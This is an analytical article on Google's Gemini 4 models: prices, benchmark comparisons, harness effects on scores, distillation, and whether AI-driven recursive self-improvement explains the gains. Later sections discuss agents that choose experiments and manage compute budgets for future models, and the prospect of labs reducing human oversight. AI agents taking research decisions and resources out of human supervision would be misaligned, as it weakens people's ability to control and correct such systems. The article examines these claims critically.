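Google disclosed little about how it made Carbon. At the October launch it published no technical report or parameter count. paddo quotes Carbon's model card as describing the model as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". The card for an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), has the same line about Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for details of the architecture.

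The wording suggests that Carbon shares Argon's basic design. It is unclear whether Google continued pre-training, changed only the post-training, or mainly trained the model to work longer on each problem. Google announced Carbon four weeks after Argon, which is very little time to pre-train a large model from scratch, so Carbon is most likely Argon with more post-training. However, Google could have started work on Carbon long before it announced Argon.

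According to HelenTech, Google said the short gap between releases was possible because researchers and models were working together to improve the models' abilities. Google made the statement a month before Kavukcuoglu's interview with the Financial Times. The company does not appear to have named any part of Carbon's development that earlier models carried out.

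## Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon

Google built Hydrogen for tasks people and companies do many times a day, such as fixing a small bug or updating customer records, where speed and cost matter a great deal. Kavukcuoglu called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows". Neon is for harder coding, analysis and scientific work that comes up too often to justify using Carbon each time.

According to 박 (2026), in *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시*, Google advises developers to start new projects on Hydrogen and move to Neon if Hydrogen isn't good enough but the task doesn't need Carbon's extra checking. For bulk translation and summarising, Google still recommends an older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

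### Price, speed and access

| | Hydrogen | Neon | Argon (from 1 December) | Carbon (from 1 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Output, per million tokens | $7.50 | $15.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 | $0.45 | $0.90 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Highest thinking level | Extra high | Extra high | High | High |
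| Who can use it in the Gemini app | Everyone | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | AI Ultra subscribers |

Hydrogen was the first Gemini 4 model available for free. 钛媒体's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen来了，所有人都能用* reports that free users get it when the Gemini app picks a model for them, while subscribers can select it themselves. Developers also have a free tier, though Google may use their data to improve its products.

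Hydrogen succeeds the Flash line, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs half as much as Hydrogen until the end of December, when its price rises to match. Google claims Hydrogen is 2.5 times faster than 3.8 Flash. An invitation-only tier offers Hydrogen at half price to customers who let Google use their requests to improve its products.

Google released Neon to developers, companies and subscribers on the day it announced the model. Unlike Argon and Carbon, the standard version of Neon had no early-access period for cybersecurity defenders. Developers need a paid account to use it.

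Carbon had an introductory discount until 30 November and Neon did not, so Neon's tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's until then. They now cost 25% less. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compared the two models at their highest thinking levels. Neon cost $6.44 per task, while Carbon cost $7.76 at full price and would have cost $3.88, or 40% less than Neon, at its November prices. Neon took about 21 minutes per task and Carbon took about 36. Neon generated about 15% more tokens, but at 110 per second against Carbon's 57.

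Neon is better value at its default level, "high", which is one step below its maximum. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at this level matched Carbon's overall score for less than half of Carbon's full-price cost. Google estimates a smaller saving at that level, 32% per task, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). The two figures may be based on different tasks.

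박 notes that Neon at its highest level cost 36% less than Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum, but more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a higher overall score.

### Using Hydrogen and Carbon together

On the day it released Hydrogen, Google added an option to Antigravity called Orchestrator, which uses Hydrogen and Carbon on the same task. Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* explains that running several Carbon agents on every routine step is slow and uses up a subscriber's allowance. The developer paddo ran into the allowance limit with Carbon.

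Many companies save money with a router, a program that estimates a task's difficulty from the user's first message and sends the whole task to the cheapest suitable model. This works badly when the difficulty only becomes clear later. For example, a request to fix a login error may look simple until the agent traces the error to a faulty database. Orchestrator can switch back and forth between Hydrogen and Carbon as the work goes on.

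### Hydrogen's scores

Google DeepMind compared Hydrogen with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on ten tests. Bold marks the best score in each row.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Hydrogen | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-sweep | Coding | **13.5%** | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command-line jobs | 57.0% | **63.9%** | no score |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional computer work | **71.6%** | 60.4% | 69.8% |
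| AutomationBench-AA | Business tasks | **76.1%** | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated business | **$14,549** | $11,165 | $9,107 |
| OSWorld-2.1 (offline subset) | Computer use | 77.6% | **83.9%** | 74.2% |
| MKA | Work with complex visual files | **53.4%** | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| Chartography | Understanding images | **66.6%** | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 51.4% | **59.9%** | 58.3% |
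| HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions | **58.8%** | 53.3% | 47.3% |

Hydrogen came first on seven of the ten. Its results on business and professional work were especially good for a cheap model. On Agents' Last Exam it matched the 71.6% that Google lists for Opus 5.5, a larger Anthropic model, and on Vending-Bench 2 it finished with 30% more money than Sonnet.

Sonnet won the other three tests. It led by 6.3 points on OSWorld, where Argon and Carbon had also trailed an Anthropic model, so operating a computer through its screen looks like a weakness of the whole Gemini 4 family. Hydrogen also did worse than Sonnet on Terminal-Bench, which is close to the everyday coding Google recommends Hydrogen for.

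Hydrogen outscored Argon on Agents' Last Exam, Vending-Bench 2 and OSWorld, but scored five points lower on Chartography. Argon had been on general release for only 30 days, and its full price per token is more than two and a half times Hydrogen's.

### Neon's scores

Google compared Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Neon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
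|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.1 | Coding | **65.4%** | 58.1% | no score |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command-line jobs | 65.2% | **65.8%** | 61.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 46.2% | **47.3%** | 43.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks | **56.3%** | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional computer work | **75.8%** | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| RiemannBench | Mathematics | **84.0%** | 80.0% | 80.0% |
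| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | **70.5%** | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions | **71.3%** | 67.9% | 64.0% |
| Chartography | Understanding images | 73.5% | 66.3% | **75.1%** |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | **89.0%** | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| GraphWalks (256,000 to 1 million tokens) | Long texts | **95.2%** | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| CWE-Bench v2 | Fixing security flaws | **70.7%** | 67.1% | 66.0% |
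| SEC-bench Pro | Finding security flaws | **90.5%** | no score | 88.3% |

Neon's clearest wins were on AutomationBench, where it led by almost 14 points, and GraphWalks, where it led by 15. Its four-point lead on RiemannBench is much weaker evidence because that test appears to be very small.

Opus 5.5 beat Neon by 0.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and by 1.1 points on FrontierCode 2.0. Gaps this small could easily disappear in another run. The Terminal-Bench scores are adjusted for cheating, presumably by not counting tasks that a model passed using a forbidden method.

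Google compared Neon with similarly priced rivals. 박 points out that Google's table omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that ranked above Neon on Artificial Analysis' overall index. Neon's 70.7% on CWE-Bench v2 was the highest score of the three models in the table, but Fable 5.2 scored 75.0%.

The security scores come from Neon with its safety filters turned off. On ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a given flaw into a working attack, Neon scored 48.3%, below Carbon but above Argon's 42.0%. Google had reserved Argon for defenders for two weeks, but it released Neon to the public with no waiting period, perhaps because it trusted the guardrails it had developed for the two earlier models.

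### How a harness changes a score

Google tested Neon twice on SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark, with a different harness each time.

| SWE-sweep harness | Neon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own | **39.0%** | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Mini-SWE | **12.8%** | 3.6% | 11.6% |

The provider's harness is presumably the coding tool each company makes for its own models. Mini-SWE appears to be mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program that gives a model little more than a command line.

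Suppose a model must fix a bug that involves five files. In a simple harness, it has to find the files with basic search commands, remember what it has read, and decide when to run the tests. A richer harness might index the code, run the tests after every edit, and summarize the conversation when it gets too long. It might also start a second agent to review the fix. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but the second system is much more likely to succeed.

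Neon scored three times as high with Google's harness as with Mini-SWE, but Sol scored lower with OpenAI's harness than with Mini-SWE. Neon led Sol by 30.7 points when each model used its provider's harness, and by only 1.2 points when both used Mini-SWE.

Carbon scored 9.6% on the same benchmark. Google's table for Carbon doesn't name the harness, but it was probably Mini-SWE, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.6% both in that table and with Mini-SWE in Neon's table. If so, the fair comparison is with Neon's 12.8%, not its 39.0%. Neon then solved about a third more than Carbon, which is a real gain in eight days but much smaller than the fourfold gain implied by the 39.0% score.

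Hydrogen's 13.5% is harder to compare with the other scores, because Google's table for Hydrogen doesn't name the harness either and shares no models with the other two tables on this test. Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model, did slightly better than both of the larger ones if the harness was Mini-SWE, but far worse than Neon if it was Google's own.

The 39.0% score measures Neon and Google's tool together, so it is still useful to a developer who plans to run Neon in that tool. The Mini-SWE score is better for judging how much the model itself improved.

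### How Neon caught up with Carbon

Neon ranks below Carbon in Google's line-up and costs less, yet it beat Carbon by 2.4 points on AutomationBench, 2.3 on SEC-bench Pro and 1.0 on Chartography. It trailed by 1.0 on GraphWalks, 1.6 on Agents' Last Exam and 6.5 on ExploitGym. Most of Neon's apparent gain on RiemannBench, from Carbon's 72.0% to 84.0%, is probably not real. The two scores come from different tables, and Opus 5.5's score rose from 69.6% to 80.0% between them, so something about the test or the way Google ran it must have changed.

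Extra thinking explains a small part of Neon's success. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index at its highest thinking level, which Carbon doesn't have, against 60 for Carbon. 박 gives Neon's score at the ordinary high level as 59.6. More thinking can also lower Neon's score, as it did on GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, where Neon scored 33.4% at the high level and 28.0% at the highest.

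The costs also count against extra thinking as the main explanation. At the high level, Neon did as well as Carbon for less than half the money, although its tokens are only 25% cheaper. It must therefore have used less than about two-thirds as many tokens (0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67), so Google must have improved something else.

One known way to get this result is distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in a 2015 paper while at Google.

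In ordinary pre-training, the model is trained only on the word that came next in a text. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training rewards a high probability for "Canberra" and treats every other word as equally wrong. A teacher model gives more information because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It might give Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.03. The student can learn from these numbers that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, and that both are far more likely than "banana".

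The training software measures how far the student is from the teacher with a loss:

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. If the student starts with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three cities, the loss is about 0.61. Training pushes the loss towards its minimum of about 0.39, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

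Developers can also train the student on complete answers. Suppose Carbon attempts 1,000 programming tasks and 600 of its programs pass the tests. Google could train the student only on those 600, perhaps choosing the shortest solution where a task has several. The student would then be copying work that is better than Carbon's average. With further reinforcement learning, it could equal or beat Carbon on some tasks while writing less.

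Distillation would fit much of what is known about Neon. A smaller model needs fewer calculations for each token, which could explain why Neon generates text almost twice as fast as Carbon. But faster chips or fewer users per chip could also explain the difference.

Distillation would also count as AI helping to build AI, but in a limited sense. The larger model supplies training material for a cheaper one, while people can still choose the method, the tasks and the size of the student model. This makes existing ability available at lower cost, but on its own it doesn't give Google a stronger model than Carbon.

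In 2024 Hassabis said that Google had trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distilling the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes that model as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation", a phrase that doesn't specify a method.

박 reports that Neon's model card describes the model as adapted from Carbon and lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. "Adapted" could mean that Google distilled Carbon, removed part of its network and retrained the rest, or gave a related model newer post-training. Coverage of the Hydrogen and Neon launches includes no statement by Google that it distilled either model.

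## Kavukcuoglu's case that self-improvement drove the gains

If Google distilled Neon from Carbon, one model helped make another. Kavukcuoglu's claim in the Financial Times interview was much broader, covering both the jump in ability and the faster releases.

### What he told the Financial Times

News outlets that reported the interview paraphrased his claim with different strengths. The News International wrote that he described self-improvement as "a major factor", and Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported it as "a significant factor". Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, wrote that it "powered" the progress, while 羅 wrote only that the two were related. A major factor can be one of several, but a reader would take "powered" to mean the main cause.

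In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu also attributed the gains to Google's long practice of developing its own chips, data centres, models, software and products, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a short Chinese report.

The reporters also seem to have supplied the lists of what the AI does. The News International says AI helps scientists design, train, debug and enhance new models. Faisal's list is more technical: designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Both are reasonable explanations of the term, but neither report presents its list as a quotation, so they are weak evidence of what Google did for Gemini 4.

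According to 观点新媒体, he said that staying at the frontier was Google's top priority and that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a long-term goal. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also said that Google would not completely give up human oversight, which would still allow the company to reduce it.

Google has a financial reason to make this case. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Investors want to hear that the spending is already speeding up progress, though Kavukcuoglu could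 still be right.

### How the loop would work

The case for believing him starts with how many separate jobs go into building a model. Current AI could plausibly help with most of them:

- **Writing code.** Training needs software that feeds data to thousands of chips, saves progress and recovers when a chip fails. An agent can write and test a first version for an engineer to review.
- **Designing and running experiments.** Developers can't afford to try every idea at full size, so they train small models with and without a change and check whether the benefit lasts as the models get bigger. Agents can propose changes, start the runs and compare the results overnight.
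- **Tuning settings.** One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the software adjusts the parameters after each batch. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes time.
- **Making training data.** A model can write practice problems for its successor and supply worked solutions.
- **Debugging.** When a run starts to go wrong, an agent can search the logs for the faulty chip or corrupted data. Finding the fault an hour sooner saves an hour on every chip in the run.
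- **Speeding up chips.** AI can rewrite the low-level code that performs the calculations, or improve the design of the chips themselves.

Help with only one job has a limited effect. The table illustrates this with an imaginary project that takes 100 days without AI, with the jobs done one after another. The figures do not come from Google.

| Part of the project | Days without AI | Speed-up | Days with AI |
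|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 30 | 2× | 15 |
| Designing experiments and analysing results | 20 | 1.5× | 13 |
| Running the experiments | 25 | 1.2× | 21 |
| Making training data | 10 | 2× | 5 |
| Final training run | 15 | 1.05× | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 1.46× | 68 |

Moderate AI help with every part of the project shortens it by about a third. If AI instead did all the coding instantly but helped with nothing else, the project would still take 70 days. So it matters whether Google's agents also help with experiments.

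Savings in computing power, by contrast, multiply. Suppose faster chip code, better data and a better training method each let Google get 10% more out of the same chips. Together they would give about 33% more (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). Google could use the extra capacity to finish sooner or to train a stronger model, so the same savings could explain both faster releases and better scores.

For the process to be recursive, the improved model also has to be a better helper than the previous one. The next table shows four successive models, again with invented numbers. In the second row, AI removes 20 days from every project after the first. In the third, each project takes 20% less time than the one before. The last row keeps the 20% improvement, but 40 days of each project are work AI can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run or safety tests.

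| Days to build each model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Help that stays the same | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 340 |
| Help that keeps improving | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 295 |
| Improving help, with 40 fixed days | 100 | 88 | 78 | 71 | 337 |

If the third row continued forever, the total would approach 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 days, with an unlimited number of models built in that time. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" rely on this logic. It can't happen in the last row, where the fixed days mean that every model takes at least 40 days.

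The totals in the second and fourth rows are almost the same. A company with a useful but unchanging coding tool could therefore release four models about as quickly as one with a real self-improvement loop. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know how much each new model sped up research, or follow the companies for much longer than one autumn.

The self-improvement loop for Gemini 4 presumably began with the Gemini 3 generation. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, Kavukcuoglu said in September that Gemini 4 was in an early phase of post-training. Google had probably finished most of Argon's pre-training by then, so AI help with pre-training must have come from older or unreleased models. Argon could have helped with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, mostly in post-training.

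### AlphaEvolve, an earlier loop

Google had already used Gemini to speed up Gemini's training. In May 2025, it announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models suggest changes to the first program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and keeps the most promising ones. It then gives those to the models as examples for the next round.

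In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) reported several uses of the system inside Google. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. It simplified a circuit for a future Google AI chip. It also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on AI chips, by 23% on average. Gemini's training uses this kernel to multiply large grids of numbers, and the faster version cut total training time by 1%.

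The time saved by speeding up one calculation depends on how much of the training run it takes up. A 23% speed-up reduces the time for that calculation by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If this saved only 1% of total training time, the calculation must have taken up roughly 5% of it.

That saving is still worth a lot of money when a run uses thousands of chips, and it came from a Gemini model improving the training of later ones. But Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said each turn of the loop took months. If self-improvement became a major factor by autumn 2026, either the savings had since grown a lot or AI had begun to help with much more of the work.

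AlphaEvolve later spread beyond Google's own engineering. In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and in December Google began offering it to some cloud customers. By Argon's launch, Google was reporting similar optimisation work by general-purpose agents, including the faster chemistry software and more efficient use of data-centre memory.

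AlphaEvolve's speed-ups, like Argon's, depend on work that a program can score. A new training method is much harder to score, because someone has to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore good evidence that AI can help with chips and code, but weaker evidence that it can help with research ideas.

### Google's figures for its own engineers

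Google reported that engineers using Argon submitted over 35% more agent-written code, with nearly a third fewer rollbacks, which undo changes after they have caused problems. The drop in rollbacks is evidence that the agents were not simply producing more bad code.

Suppose agents had previously written 100 changes, of which engineers rolled back three. Agents would now write 135 and engineers would roll back two, leaving 133 changes in use instead of 97. But the increase from 100 to 135 covers only code that agents wrote. If engineers gave agents 35 changes they would otherwise have written themselves, Google would get no more code than before, though the engineers would have more time for other work.

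According to The News International, Google's 217-page safety report on Argon states that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The report also states that the share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters or more of the work rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, though around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

The doubling took only five months and happened while Google was finishing Gemini 4, so the timing fits Kavukcuoglu's account. The 88% figure suggests that engineers worked closely with the agents rather than handing over whole jobs. If an engineer corrects an agent five times before accepting its code, AI may write almost all of the lines but save only part of the engineer's time.

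None of these figures measures the speed of research. A lab can write twice as much code without finding useful ideas any faster, especially if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

The 2.85-fold speed-up of the Gemma model is more directly relevant to self-improvement. Running a trained model, known as inference, is a large part of reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt each task many times. The speed-up cuts the time needed for the same number of attempts by 65%. A similar gain on Gemini would let Google do far more post-training with the same chips. But the Gemma model is tiny compared with a frontier model, and engineers may already have removed most of the waste from Gemini's code.

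### The agents that run experiments

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, published the day after the Financial Times interview, reported that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop future Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu had made that claim earlier, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Is Gemini our path to AGI?*, released on 19 November, the day after Neon came out.

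Other outlets had reported this before the interview. Schock, relying on a summary by the technology site The Decoder, wrote in German on 25 November that the agents plan experiments for the next Gemini model and analyse the results. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, added that they decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets.

Kavukcuoglu's statement, as reported, is consistent with two different meanings of "control". Google might give an agent 1,000 hours of chip time and tell it to find the best learning rate for a small model. The agent would choose the experiments and allocate the chip time, but a person would have chosen the question. Or Google might let agents decide that the learning rate isn't worth studying and spend the time on a new architecture instead.

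Google has not disclosed what share of computing power the agents control, or how much of the recent improvement came from automated research, Radar Digital notes. The share matters because giving agents 1% of the computing power for experiments would be an interesting trial, while with half of it they would be doing much of the lab's research.

The experiments are also for future models. Agents may have done similar work on Gemini 4, but the podcast claim, as reported, does not show that they did. It is better evidence of what Google was doing in November than of why Argon or Carbon turned out well.

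Some reporting supports an earlier start. According to Schock, The Information had reported that agents were already running parts of model training under human supervision. Schock mentions this report alongside Kavukcuoglu's September appearance, when Google was still working on Argon. Kavukcuoglu's interview with The Information also covered when autonomous systems would arrive.

Kavukcuoglu made two other remarks on the podcast that complicate his case. Schock reports that he described each generation of Gemini as a hand-built one-off rather than the product of a fixed recipe. If so, people's judgement still shapes much of each model, though agents could take over some of the routine work around it. He also said that teams were already working on successors in parallel, which can bring releases closer together even when no single model takes less time to build.

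Kavukcuoglu argued that no benchmark would ever show when a lab had reached AGI. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products enough to let them make decisions, much as they trust colleagues. By that standard, giving agents a budget and a choice of experiments would be a step towards AGI inside the lab, though Google's trust in the agents would not show that their choices had been good.

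### Which kind of self-improvement he claimed

Much of the confusion about the interview comes from using one term for three different situations.

| Meaning | What people do | Kavukcuoglu's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up engineers | Choose the work, guide the model and approve the result | Consistent with his interview and with Google's code figures |
| AI runs parts of the research | Set goals and limits, then supervise agents that choose and run experiments | Said on the podcast that this was happening for future Gemini models |
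| AI improves itself without people | Nothing essential | Said that Google was still far from this |

In May, Google DeepMind CEO Hassabis spoke of "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He also said that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu went further in November, saying that agents were running experiments themselves.

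Radar Digital reports that Kavukcuoglu considered the lab still far from a complete cycle, in which a system could develop one generation of models after another without human intervention. Efrati's definition of the term, AI that can "automatically create better versions of itself", comes close to that complete cycle. A reader who applied this definition to the Financial Times interview would think that Kavukcuoglu had claimed something he denied ten days earlier.

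Kavukcuoglu asserted that AI helped people build Gemini 4 and that this help was a major reason for the results. The first claim is easy to believe, given AlphaEvolve and the amount of code that agents now write at Google. Google has not published the comparison that would test the second claim, such as how long a team takes to reach the same improvement with and without its agents.

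## Other explanations for the gains

Google might have got much the same results by training a bigger model on more chips, taking longer than planned, and releasing it in four parts. Pichai described most of this to investors on 22 July, four months before Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* made part of the argument in July, concluding that Google needed a more capable base model before it could catch up with its rivals. The rest is a reconstruction from the public record, mainly Google's statements.

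### Google's position before Argon

Google had planned to release a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but was still testing it on 22 July. On that day's earnings call, analysts asked why the model was late and whether Google had lost its lead to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). Pichai said Google still led in many respects but needed to improve at coding, especially coding by agents. Developers did not get a new large model until Argon in October.

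Google was losing senior researchers too. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, had gone to Anthropic. Dean and Vinyals left in August.

Google kept releasing smaller Flash models during this period. The day before the call, it announced Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Pichai said had gained more than 10 points on a coding benchmark, apparently DeepSWE, while using fewer tokens than 3.5 Flash. Google was therefore already improving at coding, its weakest area, before the reorganisation. Its engineers could have reused the same training tasks and methods for Gemini 4.

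### A larger pre-training run

Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors, "We have started our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4." According to AllMind's transcript of the call, when a JPMorgan analyst asked whether Google could stay at the frontier, he said the next generation would need "much larger base models" (a base model is what pre-training produces).

Larger runs tend to produce better models even if the developer has no new ideas. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

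loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. Doubling N shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling D shrinks the third by about 18%. Doubling both takes roughly four times as much computation.

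A lower loss usually brings better benchmark results, but the formula can't predict the score on a particular test. It also can't show how much of Argon's improvement came from size, because Pichai didn't say how much larger the new base model was. Argon's full price is nearly double that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is consistent with a larger model, but Google could have had other reasons to charge more.

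Even so, this is probably the best single alternative to Kavukcuoglu's explanation, because Google's chief executive said in advance that the company needed a bigger base model to compete, and the model it then released was competitive.

### More computing power

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, most of it for technical infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Pichai Expects Gemini 5.0 to Improve on Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the July call, Alphabet raised its forecast for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner than expected. Kataria (2026) reported in *Alphabet postQ* that the spending turned the company's free cash flow negative.

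Pichai also told analysts that Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs, go first to developing frontier models, and that Search, YouTube and cloud customers share the rest. He said Google was putting a lot of its computing power into Gemini 4.

More chips would help with more than the final training run. A research team that can test 100 ideas a week instead of 50 will probably find more good ones, even if people write all the code and analyse all the results. Extra chips also let a model attempt more practice problems during reinforcement learning. From outside, the resulting gains would look very similar to gains from AI speeding up research.

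However, the spending figures cover Alphabet's whole business, and the share that went to Gemini 4 is unknown. Some of the equipment Alphabet bought in the spring may not have been running by the autumn. Serving customers also uses chips, and demand was growing quickly. Pichai reported that developers and other customers were putting about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google planned to rent outside capacity for some large cloud customers, which may have freed some of its own chips for research.

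### Months of accumulated work

A late release can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. For example, a lab's best model might gain two points a month on a test, scoring 50 in February, 58 in June and 66 in October. If the lab releases all three versions, customers see two gains of eight points. If it misses the June release, they see one gain of 16, even though the lab's progress was equally fast in both cases.

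Gemini 3.1 Pro was released in February, so comparing Argon with it covers about eight months of work. Gemini 4 may have reused some of the work on Gemini 3.5 Pro, such as training data, fixes and lessons from testing.

The accumulated delay explains Argon's gains much better than those of the rest of the family. Carbon beat Argon on 13 of 14 tests only four weeks later, and Neon then matched Carbon's overall score for less money. These later gains must have come from further work on the models or, in Carbon's case, partly from using more tokens on each problem. Google had teams working in parallel, so some of that work could have started months earlier.

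### Departures and new priorities

The departures of senior researchers are unlikely to have made the models better, but they affect who deserves credit for the gains. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had all helped lead Gemini and had left before the public could use Gemini 4. They presumably influenced its design and the methods behind it.

The departures could also support Kavukcuoglu's explanation. If Google released better models faster after losing some of its best people, AI agents may have done part of their work. But Google still has many other researchers, and losing a few leaders may not affect its products for a year or more.

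The August reorganisation could have helped simply because fewer executives had to agree before a launch, now that Kavukcuoglu was in charge of both the models and the Gemini app. He could also have moved staff to Gemini 4 or decided to release a version as soon as it was good enough, but there is little direct evidence that he did either. Pichai had already described Gemini 4 and coding as priorities in July, so the new structure probably helped Google carry out an existing plan.

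### One family in four launches

The faster releases were part of that plan too. On the July call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release models more quickly. Pichai replied that Google would use Gemini 4 as a baseline and "rapidly iterate" on it, and that releases "almost at a monthly cadence" were part of the roadmap, according to AllMind.

This is a sensible way to use an expensive training run. Once the base model exists, the launches can follow one another closely.

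The four models came out an average of 12 days apart. Counting from Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and excluding the Flash models, Google released four models in about nine months, or roughly one every ten weeks, but that average includes the time spent building the base model.

Splitting up the family also makes the evidence for progress look stronger than it is, because the same improvement can be counted three times. Google describes Carbon as based on Argon and Neon as adapted from Carbon, so an improvement in Argon can appear in all three. For example, Argon was already far ahead of its rivals at searching very long texts, and Carbon and Neon kept that lead.

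Google moved faster than Pichai had promised. It announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, Hydrogen 15 days after Carbon, and Neon six days after Hydrogen. A roadmap of monthly releases doesn't fully explain those gaps, but Google could have finished several versions at about the same time and spaced out the announcements.

### Why timing can't separate the causes

| Date in 2026 | Stage of Gemini 4 |
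|---|---|
| March | Neon's knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of the latest events in its training data |
| By 22 July | Google has started pre-training and planned near-monthly releases |
| 5 August | Kavukcuoglu takes charge |
| September | Kavukcuoglu describes Gemini 4 as being in early post-training |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon to developers and subscribers |

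Google began the pre-training run at least two weeks before Kavukcuoglu took over and announced Argon eight weeks after he did. In those eight weeks, a new head could change the post-training and the release plans, but could hardly choose a new design, collect the data, and pre-train and test a frontier model. The chip supply depended on even older decisions because, according to EconoTimes, Google plans its computing resources years ahead.

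This is a good reason not to credit Gemini 4 to the change of leadership. It is a much weaker objection to what Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times, because he credited AI, which Google was using to build its models long before August.

The gains are hard to attribute because the possible causes all changed at about the same time. Between spring and autumn, Google trained a larger model, added chips, changed its management and let agents write far more of its code. If a new model scores 20 points higher than the old one, the larger training run could have added 15 points and AI help five, or the reverse, and the release dates would be the same either way. The later launches don't help separate the causes, because those models share much of Argon's development.

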